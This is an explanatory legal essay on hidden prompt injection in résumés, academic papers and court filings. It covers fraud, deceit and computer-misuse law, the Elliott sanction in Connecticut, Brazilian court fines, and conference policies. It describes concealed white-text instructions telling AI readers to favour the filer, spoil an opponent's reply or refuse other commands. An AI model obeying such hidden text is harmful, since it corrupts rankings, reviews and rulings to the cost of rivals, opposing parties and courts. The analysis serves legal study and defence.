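English and US fraud law protect money and property, so they don't cover a deception aimed only at prestige. Section 5 of the Fraud Act limits gain and loss to money or other property, but either can be temporary, and loss includes not getting what one might otherwise have got. The rival's lost salary could therefore count as a loss, because an applicant who sets out to take the only post available also sets out to deprive the next candidate of it. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove an intent to cause that loss, since the applicant's own salary is already a gain.

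The US Supreme Court has decided two cases that bear closely on a rigged ranking. In the first, *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), Louis Ciminelli's construction company paid a lobbyist who worked with a board member of the body that awarded state-funded contracts. Together they wrote selection criteria that favoured the company, and the company won a $750 million project in Buffalo. The prosecutors argued that Ciminelli had deprived the body of information it needed to decide how to spend its money. The Court unanimously held that such information is not a traditional form of property, and overturned the appeals court's decision upholding his conviction.

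By the same reasoning, an employer's interest in an honest ranking isn't property either. A US prosecutor who charged the applicant with corrupting the employer's decision process would probably lose. The prosecutor would instead have to argue that the applicant was trying to get the salary.

That approach has been much stronger since the US Supreme Court's *Kousisis v. United States* (2025). Stamatios Kousisis and the painting company he worked for won contracts to paint a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia. In the bids, he falsely promised to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, which only passed invoices along for a fee. The painting was satisfactory, and the company made over $20 million in gross profit. The defendants argued that the state had received what it paid for. The Court upheld the convictions because using a material lie to obtain money under a contract is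 fraud, even if the work is worth the price.

A year earlier, in *United States v. Barrow* (2024), the D.C. Circuit had reached the opposite result in a case about a job application. Chance Barrow resigned from an Army investigation unit while under investigation himself, then concealed the circumstances when he applied to be a Treasury investigator. He got the job, and his performance was rated "successful." A jury convicted him of wire fraud, and the trial judge sentenced him to 17 months in prison and $77,057 in restitution. The appeals court threw out the fraud convictions because the prosecution had not shown that his lies deprived the employer of the work it was paying for. It relied on its own earlier decision in *Guertin*.

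*Kousisis* lists *Guertin* among the decisions on the side it rejected, so *Barrow*'s reasoning on wire fraud probably no longer holds. Justice Gorsuch objected to the consequence for job applicants. He agreed that the defendants were guilty but thought a victim who receives exactly what was promised has suffered no injury, and gave the example of an applicant who lies on a résumé and then does the job properly. He warned that a babysitter who denies an old conviction could face up to 20 years in prison. The majority answered that the lie must be material, which it called a demanding requirement.

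Whether a hidden prompt in a résumé is wire fraud in the United States may depend on whether it is material. In *Kousisis*, the Supreme Court did not choose between two versions of the materiality test. Under the traditional version, a lie is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it when deciding what to do, or if the defendant knew or should have known that this recipient would. A hidden prompt would probably be material under this version, because most employers would want to know that an applicant had tried to manipulate their software. The stricter version, which the government itself proposed, requires the lie to go to the essence of the bargain. Lying about having a medical degree meets that requirement if the job is a doctor's. It is doubtful that a qualified applicant's hidden prompt does, because the bargain is for the applicant's work and the prompt affected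 only how the employer chose them.

In a separate opinion, Justice Thomas suggested that a requirement may not be material if the paying party keeps paying despite knowing of violations. A defendant could make a similar argument if the employer regularly finds hidden text and interviews those applicants anyway.

English courts had to consider the question of full value for money when deciding how much of Andrewes's pay to confiscate. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, his net earnings in the period were £643,602.91, and he had £96,737.24 available. The Court of Appeal ordered no confiscation because he had done the work. The Supreme Court reversed this and allowed confiscation of the extra earnings the fraud had brought him, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Supreme Court affirms confiscation from lying applicant* (2022). If the applicant in the invented case earns $20,000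 more than they would have elsewhere, a similar calculation would start from $20,000, not the whole salary. Confiscated money goes to the state, so the rival wouldn't benefit.

Fraud is easier to establish for research grants than for jobs, because a grant applicant asks directly for money. If the funder is a US federal agency, a prosecutor can also charge the applicant with making false statements to the government, an offence that doesn't require the applicant to have sought money or property. It still requires a false statement or a concealed fact, so a hidden prompt that only gives the evaluator an order raises the same problem as it does under fraud law.

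A grade is probably not property. The US Supreme Court has held that a government licence is not property while the government still holds it, and *Kousisis* repeats the point about gaming licences. A grade is like such a licence because it has value to the student, but the school doesn't own a stock of good grades that it can lose. In the English case *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a court likewise held that a student who took an examination paper to read it in advance had not stolen its contents, because confidential information is not property. A student who hides a prompt to win a scholarship is in a different position because the scholarship is money.

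Publication is also unlikely to count as property. Journals rarely pay researchers for their papers, and some charge them. Acceptance can lead to a better job later, but in US law obtaining property must be the aim of the scheme, not just a by-product. The 18 manuscripts on Lin's list therefore probably fall outside fraud law, even if every hidden prompt worked and every author acted dishonestly. The exception would be an author who was after a cash prize or a bonus for publishing. Fraud law thus applies more readily to the applicant who hid a skill to get an ordinary job than to the professor who tried to corrupt peer review. Universities and conferences have to deal with the professor under their own rules. Courts also have their own powers. Kilpatrick's *Prompt Injection Hacking*, an alert from a US law firm, reports that a Brazilian labour court imposed sanctions over prompt injection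 in May 2026.

### When the trick fails

Many hidden prompts achieve nothing, but this is no defence to fraud in England. According to the Home Office notes, the intended gain doesn't have to happen. An applicant who hides a false claim to a degree in a file commits the offence by submitting it, even if the employer's tool ignores the claim and ranks the applicant last. US wire fraud also covers schemes that fail. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on the lie, although Justice Gorsuch adds that it must prove the defendant intended someone to rely on it.

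An applicant in England may commit a crime even before applying. Sections 6 to 8 of the Fraud Act make it an offence to possess, make or supply an article for use in fraud, and "article" includes data held in electronic form. A résumé file containing a false hidden qualification fits that description if its owner means to send it to employers. Possession carries up to five years in prison.

Making or supplying such a file carries a sentence of up to ten years, which could matter more for people who sell or share résumé templates. The supplier must know that the template is designed for fraud or intend someone to use it that way. A template that lists the user's real skills in hidden text would not qualify. A hidden prompt meant only for peer review probably wouldn't either, because deception isn't fraud unless money or property is at stake.

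### Who can sue for deceit?

Deceit is the civil claim for losses caused by a lie. The claimant must prove that the defendant made a false representation, knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true, and intended the claimant to rely on it, and that the claimant relied on it and lost money as a result. A hidden prompt that fails causes no loss, so it gives nobody a claim in deceit.

The employer is the obvious claimant, but the element in doubt is reliance, because only the tool read the text. If a recruiter acts on the tool's output, the employer has a good argument that it relied on the text through the tool. A person who lies to a messenger, expecting the messenger to pass on the substance, is generally liable to whoever receives the message and acts on it. A tool that reads a false certificate and reports that the applicant is certified has passed on the substance of the lie.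 A hidden instruction is different because the recruiter receives a ranking, which is the tool's output rather than the applicant's statement. The employer would have to base its claim on the implied representation that the résumé was free of tricks.

If no person looked at the output, a court would have to decide whose state of mind counts. Singapore's highest court faced a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over contracts made by automated trading programs, and considered what the programmer knew and believed. For a screening tool, the equivalent would be what the people who configured it knew and believed. An employer could say it set the tool to favour a certain certificate because it assumed applicants would report their certificates honestly. That is a reasonable account of reliance, but English and US courts don't have to follow the Singapore decision. Section 2(5)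 of the Fraud Act doesn't help either, because it defines a crime, not a civil wrong.

The employer must also show a loss. *Kousisis* confirms that deceit, unlike the crime of wire fraud, requires actual economic damage. Its examples apply easily to hiring: the victim passed over a cheaper bid, or had to restart the bidding at significant expense. An employer that dismisses the applicant and recruits again could claim the cost. One that keeps a competent employee has lost little or nothing, but might still be able to cancel the contract, because courts have often allowed deceived parties to do so without proof of financial loss.

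The rival has lost $60,000 but can't sue for deceit, because the applicant didn't lie to the rival and the rival didn't rely on anything. A better fit in English law is the civil wrong of causing loss by unlawful means, which applies when a defendant deliberately harms one person by wronging another. Here, deceiving the employer could be the unlawful means. When there is only one post, the applicant's gain can't be separated from the rival's loss, which weakens any defence that the applicant wished the rival no harm. The rival still has to show that the applicant wronged the employer, and if the hidden prompt was a bare order, that depends on whether it carried an implied representation.

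A rival applicant in the US has a partial precedent in *Bridge v. Phoenix Bond* (2008). Some bidders at a county's auctions lied to the county to win more than their share, and the losing bidders sued. The US Supreme Court held that they could sue even though the lies had deceived only the county. However, they sued under a federal racketeering law, which requires a pattern of offences. An applicant with one doctored résumé is very unlikely to meet that requirement, though a business that sold such résumés in bulk might.

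### Is it computer misuse?

Kilpatrick lists deceiving a hiring system, stealing data and installing malicious code as things prompt injection can do. Computer-misuse laws fit data theft better than a rigged ranking. But they would help a prosecutor if they applied, because most of the offences require neither a false statement nor a gain in property. They might therefore cover cases that fraud law mostly misses: hidden prompts that only give an order, and those that seek a better grade or a favourable review of a research paper.

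The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its best-known offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and thereby obtaining information. The Supreme Court read this narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), where a Georgia police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database even though his reason for the search was improper. It compared the test to a gate that is either up or down for a given user.

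Khanna argues in *Ignore Prior Instructions* that indirect prompt injection falls outside this test because the injector never goes through a gate. The injector puts words in their own document, and the AI system reads it with full permission. This is even clearer for a résumé. The gate is up because the employer invites applicants to upload files, and the applicant goes no further than the upload page.

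A federal appeals court ruling of 4 August 2026 lends this some support. Amazon had obtained an order stopping the AI company Perplexity from sending its agent to Amazon's website on customers' behalf. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court cancelled the order because the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. If the person who uses an AI system is the one who accesses the computer, then the employer does so when its tool reads a résumé, and the employer is entitled to. The analogy is loose, since the court was choosing between a user and an AI company, not considering someone who had hidden a prompt, and it ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win.

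Kilovaty (2024) reads the Act more broadly in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*. He argues that the restrictions built into a chatbot are a kind of gate, so a user who tricks it into producing forbidden content, such as malicious code, has accessed it without authorisation. He adds that the content counts as information obtained, even though the model generated it on the spot. He compares the trick to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an input field. The legal scholar Orin Kerr considers SQL injection plainly illegal.

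Kilovaty was writing about users' own prompts, and his argument is much weaker for hidden text in a résumé. The applicant's text produces a score that goes to the recruiter, so the applicant obtains no information. It is also unclear what gate the applicant has passed. An employer could follow Barach's advice and instruct the model to ignore any orders in the candidate's text, but if David C is right that models remain "inherently confusable", that instruction looks more like what Kerr calls a "speed bump" than a real barrier.

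Another offence under the same Act, which doesn't require access, covers anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causes damage to a computer without authorisation. Khanna doubts that ordinary language qualifies and that the injector causes the transmission, since the AI acts in between. These doubts are weaker for a résumé than for a web page that an AI happens to visit. Text is surely information, and the applicant sends it straight to the employer's system. Damage is harder to establish, because the Act defines it as impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. One misleading score arguably impairs the integrity of the ranking, but the software still works, the files are intact, and the next résumé gets a normal score.

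Khanna would amend the Act so that forcing an authorised system to act outside its user's aims counts as exceeding authorised access. This would cover hidden prompts, but it would need careful limits, because an applicant who fills a visible résumé with flattering keywords is also trying to get a result the employer doesn't want.

Section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is more promising for a prosecutor because it doesn't require a false statement, any property, or unauthorised access. It covers a person who does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, knowing it is unauthorised, and who intends to impair the operation of a program or the reliability of data, or is reckless about doing so. The impairment can be temporary, and the maximum sentence is ten years.

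An applicant would argue that the employer authorised the act by inviting résumés. The High Court rejected a similar argument in *DPP v Lennon* (2006), after a teenager sent about five million emails to his former employer. The court held that a company that can receive email normally consents to people sending it some, but not to messages meant to disrupt its system. By the same reasoning, an employer consents to receive résumés for assessment, but not commands for its software. A form that expressly forbids hidden text would make it much easier to prove that the applicant knew the employer did not consent.

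It is less certain that a hidden instruction impairs anything. If making data unreliable were enough, anyone who typed a false age into a web form would be guilty of computer misuse, and courts are likely to resist that reading. They could leave data injection, where a program processes a lie normally, to fraud law and apply section 3 to instruction injection, where the text changes what the program does. But a language model processes both in the same way, by predicting what comes next, so a defendant could argue that the program was working normally.

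## How have courts treated hidden prompts in legal filings?

Fraud and computer-misuse laws are hard to apply to a hidden prompt that only gives an instruction. But a judge who finds one in a court filing can punish it as misuse of the court's process, without proof of a false statement, a financial gain or any effect on the result. In 2026, judges did this several times in Brazil and once in the United States.

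### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut in October 2025, alleging privacy violations and discrimination. The chief clerk refused his request for a default, which is a ruling against a defendant who has missed a required step. On 24 July 2026 he filed a "Final and Conclusive Motion for Default" with tiny white text hidden under the heading and again at the end. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) reprints the text, which instructed any AI model reviewing the document to agree with it and work towards reversing the clerk's refusal. The text was an instruction injection, and its only claim about the case was that the default was already due.

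Two of Elliott's filings seemed to have more white space than his others, according to the court's order, which Koebler (2026) quotes in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that Judge Walter Spader noticed this himself while reviewing the docket on paper. He ordered Elliott to explain why the court should not sanction him, and warned him about concealing text.

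Elliott then hid text in three more filings, two of them on the morning of the hearing. The additions were a line of nonsense, a greeting expressing hope that the reader couldn't see it, and a link to a video. None contained instructions for an AI model, but the judge called it "stunning" that Elliott had continued after receiving notice of the hearing.

Elliott said he had been auditing the court's AI systems. Some of his motions had come back with only the word "DENIED", and he wanted to know whether anyone was reading them. He said the later messages were a joke. Judge Spader did not believe him, and pointed out that someone worried about the court's use of AI could have said so in visible text.

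The judge then needed a legal basis for a sanction. Connecticut had changed its court rules in June 2026 so that anyone who signs a filing vouches that they have checked any citations and evidence AI produced for them. Berman (2026) recounts in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* that Judge Spader concluded this duty didn't cover Elliott, because it concerns an AI system's output and Elliott had tampered with the input. The judge relied instead on the much older duties of good faith and candour towards a court, and on the court's inherent authority to protect its own proceedings even when no specific rule applies. That authority matters here because Elliott had no licence to lose, so only the court could act against him.

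Two arguments support the finding that Elliott broke those duties. The first is that a filing depends on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". A prosecutor would need a similar implied statement to treat a hidden prompt as fraud. This argument would help a prosecutor only a little in a résumé case, though, because a job applicant doesn't owe an employer the candour that a litigant owes a court.

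The second argument is that the hidden text is like an *ex parte* communication, a message to the court that the other side can't see or answer. Judge Spader gave the example of a party who has an automated agent secretly contact a juror during a trial. On this view, Elliott wronged the defendant as well as the court, because the defendant had no chance to reply.

Connecticut's courts don't use AI to review filings, so the instruction had no effect on any ruling. Judge Spader sanctioned Elliott anyway, because "the wrong lies in the attempt". The court therefore didn't need the evidence about success rates and reruns that a claim for compensation would require. Spader added that the text was meant for whatever tool any reader might use, which includes the tools of opposing lawyers. Elliott's attempt was harmless only by luck. Lee and Wood (2026), in *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless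 One*, advise lawyers not to rely on a court's not using AI as a defense, since courts may adopt it later.

The sanction was mild, requiring Elliott to file on paper instead of electronically. Judge Spader called this the narrowest measure that would reliably deal with the conduct, and noted that Elliott could still pursue his case. It should work because white type leaves no ink on a printed page, so a scan contains no hidden text for software to extract. The judge decided the motion separately, denying it on its merits from a printed copy, according to Jetstream Security.

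Bush and Gray think this is the first US decision to sanction a prompt injection aimed at a court. Mack (2026) reports that one law firm expects this short case to have lasting influence. But other judges don't have to follow it, because it is an unpublished ruling by a trial judge. Elliott's conduct after the warning also made it an easy case, so a litigant who hid one line, admitted it and apologised would test the reasoning better.

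### The Brazilian fines

Judge Spader drew support from a Brazilian ruling on a hidden prompt that a court's AI tool had caught. Alston Privacy describes the two cases as materially similar. The ruling appears to be a May 2026 decision by the Third Labour Court in Parauapebas, in the northern state of Pará. The dispute was between a rural worker and a farm owner, according to Pentesty's *Prompt Injection in a Brazilian Courtroom* (2026). Two lawyers had hidden white text in the petition telling any AI to contest it only superficially and not to challenge the attached documents, regardless of its other instructions. Galileu, an AI system used in Brazil's labour courts, caught the passage before it could reach the model, as Lee and Wood recount. The judge imposed a fine of a tenth of the sum at stake, about R$84,200 or US$16,000, and reported both lawyers to the bar.

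The wording of this text suggests that it targeted the defendant's AI, although Lee and Wood describe it as aimed at the court's. It refers to contesting the petition and challenging its documents, which are the defendant's job, not the judge's. Macia (2026), in *CNJ aprova orientações para combater comandos ocultos à IA em petições*, explains that lawyers increasingly upload an opponent's petition to a chatbot and ask it to draft the reply, and that others began hiding text to spoil those replies. The two lawyers' defence partly fits this explanation. They rejected the fine and said they had wanted to "protect the client from AI itself", according to Tavares (2026), in *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais*. If the opponent was the target, the court's tool caught an attempt to sabotage the other side's work. That is still misconduct, and Judge Spader's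 reasoning would cover it too.

In other cases, the hidden prompts were plainly aimed at whoever decided or summarised the case. In Ibirité, Minas Gerais, a bank's lawyers found hidden text on all 20 pages of an appeal, telling a chatbot to summarise in the plaintiff's favour. A judge imposed a fine of R$8,100 on 29 May. São Paulo's state court found a hidden command to grant free legal aid and urgent relief and to summon the defendant. Macia reports a fine of ten minimum wages over the same wording in cases from Campinas, in São Paulo state.

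A judge in Sousa, in the state of Paraíba, fined a lawyer a total of R$32,800, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026). An appeal judge, Onaldo Queiroga, refused the lawyer's urgent request to suspend the punishment, according to PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026). His refusal left the fines in force for the time being but did not finally decide whether they were lawful.

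The cases then reached Brazil's highest courts. On 25 September two justices of the Supreme Federal Court, Cristiano Zanin and Alexandre de Moraes, voted to fine a lawyer R$3,242, or two minimum wages. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (Macia, 2026) describes this as the first detection at that court. The court's technology department had alerted Zanin's office to the hidden text, two identical passages of more than 400 words that argued the lawyer's side and suggested the outcome. A lawyer could have written most of it openly, so the main wrong was hiding it from the other side.

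The second case concerned a petition for a defendant in the attacks of 8 January 2023 on Brazil's government buildings. Small text at the top contained an instruction for the AI to refuse all of "GPT's" commands. Moraes fined the lawyer R$5,000. He considered the command beyond the regular use of AI tools, according to Terra's *Moraes multa advogado de réu do 8/01 por "prompt oculto"* (2026).

| Court | Month in 2026 | Fine (approximate US dollars) | Who was fined |
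|---|---|---|---|
| Parauapebas, Pará | May | R$84,200 ($16,000) | Two lawyers |
| Ibirité, Minas Gerais | May | R$8,100 ($1,500) | Lawyer or plaintiff (reports differ) |
| Campinas, São Paulo | By June | R$16,200 ($3,100) | Apparently the lawyer |
| Sousa, Paraíba | June | R$32,800 ($6,200) | Lawyer |
| Supreme Federal Court, first case | September | R$3,242 ($600) | Lawyer (two votes for the fine) |
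| Supreme Federal Court, second case | October | R$5,000 ($950) | Lawyer, who has appealed |

The largest fine is about 26 times the smallest. The difference has little to do with harm, since nobody has shown that any of these prompts changed a decision. Part of the difference comes from how courts calculate fines. The Parauapebas court took a percentage of the amount in dispute, while others used multiples of the minimum wage. The two Supreme Federal Court fines are so small that a referral to the bar probably worries a lawyer more.

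The known cases are only a fraction of those that courts have found. The Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's top court for most non-constitutional matters, opened an internal inquiry on 20 May and had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings by 11 November (Bonin, 2026, *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*). One petition, in a murder case, contained an instruction for any AI reader to interpret it so as to accept the defence's arguments. A television investigation counted 83 cases across the state courts and the two high courts (RedeTV!, 2026, *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF*). Brazilian courts receive more than 30 million new cases a year, so 83 is a far smaller share than the roughly 1% found among résumés. But the count includes only what courts happened to catch, and no one has scanned a large sample of filings as Zhang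 and colleagues did with résumés.

### Should the lawyer or the client pay?

Elliott represented himself, so he alone was responsible for the filing. In the Brazilian cases, the lawyer usually filed the hidden text, and the client stood to gain from it.

In the first Supreme Federal Court case, which is the clearest, the lawyer represented a public servant who had lost her post after a court annulled her appointment. He admitted hiding the prompt, accepted personal responsibility, and said his client had not known about it. He said he had acted out of distress because the lower courts had not dealt with his argument. Zanin reported him to the bar and to federal prosecutors. Fining only the lawyer seems right. A client who doesn't know about a hidden prompt can't foresee or prevent it, so she does not meet the usual conditions for blame, even though she would have benefited if it had worked.

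In the second case, the lawyer said he had not known about the command, and he has appealed. Pontes (2026) reports in *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* that he had nonetheless signed and filed the petition. The law firm in the São Paulo case gave a similar explanation, saying that many people work on its documents and that it was investigating where the text came from. A lawyer may file such text unknowingly, for example by reusing a colleague's template that contains white text.

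A signature is a good reason to hold a lawyer responsible for failing to check a document, because the lawyer is the last person who can stop it from reaching the court. It is weaker evidence that the lawyer intended to deceive. Treating careless and dishonest lawyers alike punishes carelessness as if it were cheating, but accepting every denial gives firms a reason not to check for hidden text. Courts could impose a small fixed penalty for any filing that contains hidden text, and reserve heavier penalties and referral to prosecutors for cases where there is evidence that the signer knew about it.

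Brazilian law complicates the choice between fining the lawyer and fining the client. Article 77 of the Code of Civil Procedure lets judges fine people who obstruct justice, but it exempts lawyers and leaves their discipline to the bar, which the judge must notify. The code's separate fines for litigating in bad faith are directed at the parties. A lawyer fined by a judge may therefore have a strong ground for appeal, however bad the conduct was, while fining the client may punish someone who didn't know about the hidden prompt.

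Tavares reports that the judge in the Ibirité case fined the lawyer, while Macia reports that the judge fined the plaintiff. If Macia is right, the plaintiff, who was suing a bank, owes R$8,100 for text that their lawyer hid, and would have to try to recover the money from that lawyer. It would be better for the person who hid or knowingly filed the text to pay the penalty, and for the client to lose only whatever unfair advantage it brought. In the 8 January case, the client's own matter went ahead. Jornal de Brasília's *Moraes multa advogado por comando oculto em petição ao STF* (2026) reports that Moraes also ordered immediate compliance with a non-prosecution agreement made with the prosecutor-general.

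### Do judges have to reveal that they used AI?

The National Council of Justice, which oversees Brazil's courts, responded on 9 June 2026 with a technical note to judges. The note describes prompt injection as a threat that follows from how language models work and is no longer hypothetical. It warns that hidden text can expose restricted information as well as distort a model's output. Rodrigo Badaró, the council member in charge, argued that courts have a duty to treat defence against such manipulation as a necessary part of information security. The note, which the council sent to every court in the country, is guidance, though Badaró left open the possibility of binding rules later. RedeTV! reported that courts have since told staff to inspect documents before giving them to an AI system.

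The council already required a human to review AI output and banned decisions made entirely by automated systems. Under its Resolution 615 of 2025, a judge who uses generative AI to help draft a decision may choose whether to mention this in the decision. The court's internal system must log the use automatically, for statistics, monitoring and possible audits.

So a Brazilian litigant can lose a case without learning that an AI system read the filings. The log preserves some evidence, but it exists for oversight by the court system, and the rule doesn't promise the parties a copy. A record showing only that a judge used AI would also prove little, because it wouldn't contain enough information to rerun the system on the filings.

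There is a reasonable argument for letting judges keep their use of AI tools private. Judges don't normally tell the parties which law clerk summarised the case or what the summary contained, and the judge is responsible for the decision either way. If every decision listed the software used, losing parties might appeal over the software instead of the law. Hidden prompts weaken the comparison, however, because a litigant can't normally slip private instructions to a clerk. If a filing could contain such instructions, the other side has a much stronger interest in knowing that an AI tool read it.

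Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* notes that US courts differ in how they use AI to review briefs and don't always disclose their approach. Judge Spader volunteered that he had used Google's Gemini to translate the Brazilian ruling and an AI feature of the legal database Westlaw to check his authorities. Zanin said that he doesn't use AI in his analyses. Both disclosures were easy to make because neither judge had let an AI system assess the filing with the hidden text. A judge would find it much harder to disclose that an AI tool had read the hidden text and recommended the outcome the text was written to produce.

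### When a judge is actually misled

In November 2025, before any of these rulings, the Louisiana appeals judge Scott Schlegel asked in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* whether a court's systems might "ingest one document while the judge reads another". None of the known sanctions involves a judge who was shown to have been misled in this way, partly because courts can only punish the attempts they discover, and a successful attempt may leave nothing suspicious to find.

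The São Paulo petition comes closest to a test. A lawyer filed it in 2025, and the court did not find the hidden text until May 2026. The lawyer requested orders that judges often make before the defendant has answered. If a judge had granted urgent relief against the bank because an AI summary recommended it, fining the lawyer would not have undone the order or repaid the bank's losses.

An early order is fairly easy to fix, because the judge can read a clean copy and decide again. Judge Spader set a good model with Elliott's motion by deciding it on the visible text and punishing the hiding separately. A final judgment is harder to reopen. Brazil's code allows a court to set one aside, generally within two years, if it resulted from the winning party's deceit. If a lawyer hid the prompt without telling the client, a court would first have to decide whether the lawyer's deceit counts as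 the party's.

*Hazel-Atlas Glass v. Hartford-Empire*, a 1944 US Supreme Court case, might help a party that lost to an opponent who used a hidden prompt. A company's lawyers had written an article praising its invention and published it under the name of a supposedly independent expert. An appeals court relied on the article when it ruled for the company. Years later, the Supreme Court had the judgment set aside. It refused to let the company argue that the article had made no difference, because the company had thought it important enough to plant. The same reasoning could apply to a hidden prompt, in which case the losing party would not have to rerun the AI many times to show that the prompt probably changed the result.

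But courts reserve this remedy for serious corruption of the judicial process, and the scheme in *Hazel-Atlas* was elaborate. A court might treat a single hidden line as ordinary fraud by an opposing party. The federal rule on such fraud has a one-year limit, and the loser might not discover the text in that time. Reopening every such case could also waste the parties' money, since a new hearing would probably end the same way if the judge had read the whole filing and used the AI summary only to find page numbers.

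The rulings also leave open what a misled judge would be responsible for. US judges are generally immune from damages claims over their decisions, so the losing party would have to appeal or complain to a disciplinary body. The Brazilian council says that using AI doesn't relieve judges of responsibility for their decisions. No ruling yet establishes how that applies to a judge who inspected the file, used an approved tool and was still fooled.

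Reopening a case may not solve the problem raised by the Parauapebas text. If a hidden prompt leads the defendant's lawyer to file a weak reply, the judge may rule correctly on the arguments presented, without using any AI. The court's log would contain no trace of the manipulation, and the defendant's first claim might be against its own lawyer for filing the reply unchecked.

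## Does it excuse the injector that the evaluator should not have relied on AI?

Many injectors argue that the evaluator shouldn't have relied on AI, and that a hidden prompt has no effect on an evaluator who doesn't. This is often true. If the Parauapebas lawyers were aiming at their opponent, their hidden text could only have worked on a lawyer who let a chatbot draft the reply and filed it unchecked. But the person harmed would have been the farm owner, who hadn't used a chatbot. The strength of the defence depends mostly on what the hidden text asks for, because that largely determines who is harmed if it works.

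### Hot sauce in a stolen lunch

An anonymous researcher made this defence to the computer scientist Nil Mamano in the Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review*. The researcher had a paper rejected after a review they were fairly sure an AI had written. The other two reviewers leaned towards acceptance, the suspected reviewer didn't answer follow-up questions, and the editors didn't bring in anyone else. The researcher later hid a self-serving prompt in a submission, and compared it to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who keeps stealing it, saying that "nothing happens if no one breaks the rules".

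This excuse has some merit. A faked result misleads even careful readers, while a hidden prompt does not affect a reviewer who reads the paper and writes the review themselves. The researcher also had a real grievance and no obvious way to get the rule against using AI enforced.

The defence only works where a rule forbids AI, though. Employers and their recruiters usually break no rule by screening résumés with AI. Even in peer review, the rules vary. For its 2026 conference, ICLR let reviewers use AI to improve a review if they disclosed it and kept the paper confidential, so a hidden prompt could also affect a reviewer who was trying to follow the rules.

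A worse problem with the comparison is that the hidden prompt doesn't punish the reviewer the way hot sauce punishes a thief. A reviewer who pastes the paper into a chatbot gets a glowing review to submit, and the author gets a better score. The researcher called the prompt "a small payback", but it harms competing authors, who broke no rule, and readers who rely on the conference to have checked the work.

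### Is it like bribing a reviewer?

ICML rejected this defence on 11 July 2025 in a statement added to its *Publication Ethics*. The organisers wrote that a hidden prompt intended to obtain a favourable AI review is scientific misconduct, even though the conference forbade its reviewers to use AI. They compared it to an author trying to bribe a reviewer, which is misconduct even though reviewers aren't supposed to take bribes.

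A bribe is worse than a hidden prompt in that it tempts someone who might otherwise have stayed honest, whereas the prompt affects only a reviewer who has already turned to AI. But a reviewer can refuse and report a bribe, which they can't do with a prompt they don't know about. A reviewer who carelessly relies on AI is also partly a victim of the injector, whereas one who takes a bribe is an accomplice.

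ICLR's comparison to collusion has the same difficulty. The conference treats a hidden prompt as attempted collusion and, if the prompt produces a positive AI-written review, holds both author and reviewer accountable for colluding. It reasons that the author requested a positive review and received one, and that the reviewer is responsible for whatever the AI wrote. This is a sensible way to assign consequences, but it describes the reviewer's conduct poorly, because collusion normally requires two people who know what they are agreeing to.

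A closer comparison might be a student who alters an old list of grades, knowing that a lazy marker copies from it. The student has cheated the rest of the class, even though the marker shouldn't be copying. ICML's analogy is good enough for the narrow point that one person's breach of a rule doesn't give another person permission to exploit it.

ICML was lenient in practice. Its organisers learned of the hidden prompts only after making their decisions, and then found a handful of accepted papers that contained them. They contacted the authors and reported them to the conference's oversight committee and board, but didn't reject the papers, because the conference was about a week away and authors had probably arranged their travel. Lin calls hidden self-serving prompts a "questionable research practice", a milder label than misconduct, partly because some authors may have copied a template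 without thinking much about it. That is a fair reason to vary the penalty, though an author who pastes in a demand for a positive review presumably knows what it is for.

### Testing whether anyone is using AI

Some injectors say they were running a test. Examples include the Waseda professor's remark about "lazy reviewers" and Elliott's claim to have been auditing a court. Satoshi Tanaka, a research integrity expert at Kyoto Pharmaceutical University, called the professor's explanation a "poor excuse", according to infoDOCKET's *Hidden AI Prompts in Academic Papers Spark Concern About Research Integrity* (2025).

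The audit defence is stronger in principle than the hot-sauce one, because people have a legitimate interest in knowing whether a machine judged them. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three aims an author may have: to make the AI refuse to review the paper, to make it leave a sign that reveals its use, and to win a good review. The paper treats only the third as malicious.

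A demand for praise is also a bad test. If a positive review comes back, the author can't tell whether an AI obeyed the hidden text, an AI liked the paper anyway, or a human reviewer liked it. When Collu and colleagues gave GPT-4o two papers that ICLR had rejected, its average ratings were 8.3 and 8 out of 10 without any hidden text. Adding a prompt copied from real manuscripts changed them to 8.7 and 8, so an author would have learned almost nothing from the ratings.

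A real test for AI use is a prompt that would produce something a human reviewer would be unlikely to write. Lin's example is an instruction to review a completely different paper. The tester also has to act on the result. An author whose demand for praise had worked would have to report the resulting recommendation to accept, and would probably lose it. When Mamano asked the hot-sauce researcher about using a prompt that wasn't self-serving, the researcher said they hadn't thought of it at the time but would choose one in hindsight, mainly because it might carry less risk of rejection.

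Detection prompts and subversive prompts are both hidden, and both exploit the same weakness in the model. The main moral difference is that a detection prompt truthfully reveals that a reviewer used AI and leaves the paper to be judged on its merits, while a subversive prompt produces false information, a favourable judgment that nobody reached by assessing the work. ICML made the same distinction in its 2025 statement, which accepted hidden prompts meant only to detect AI use.

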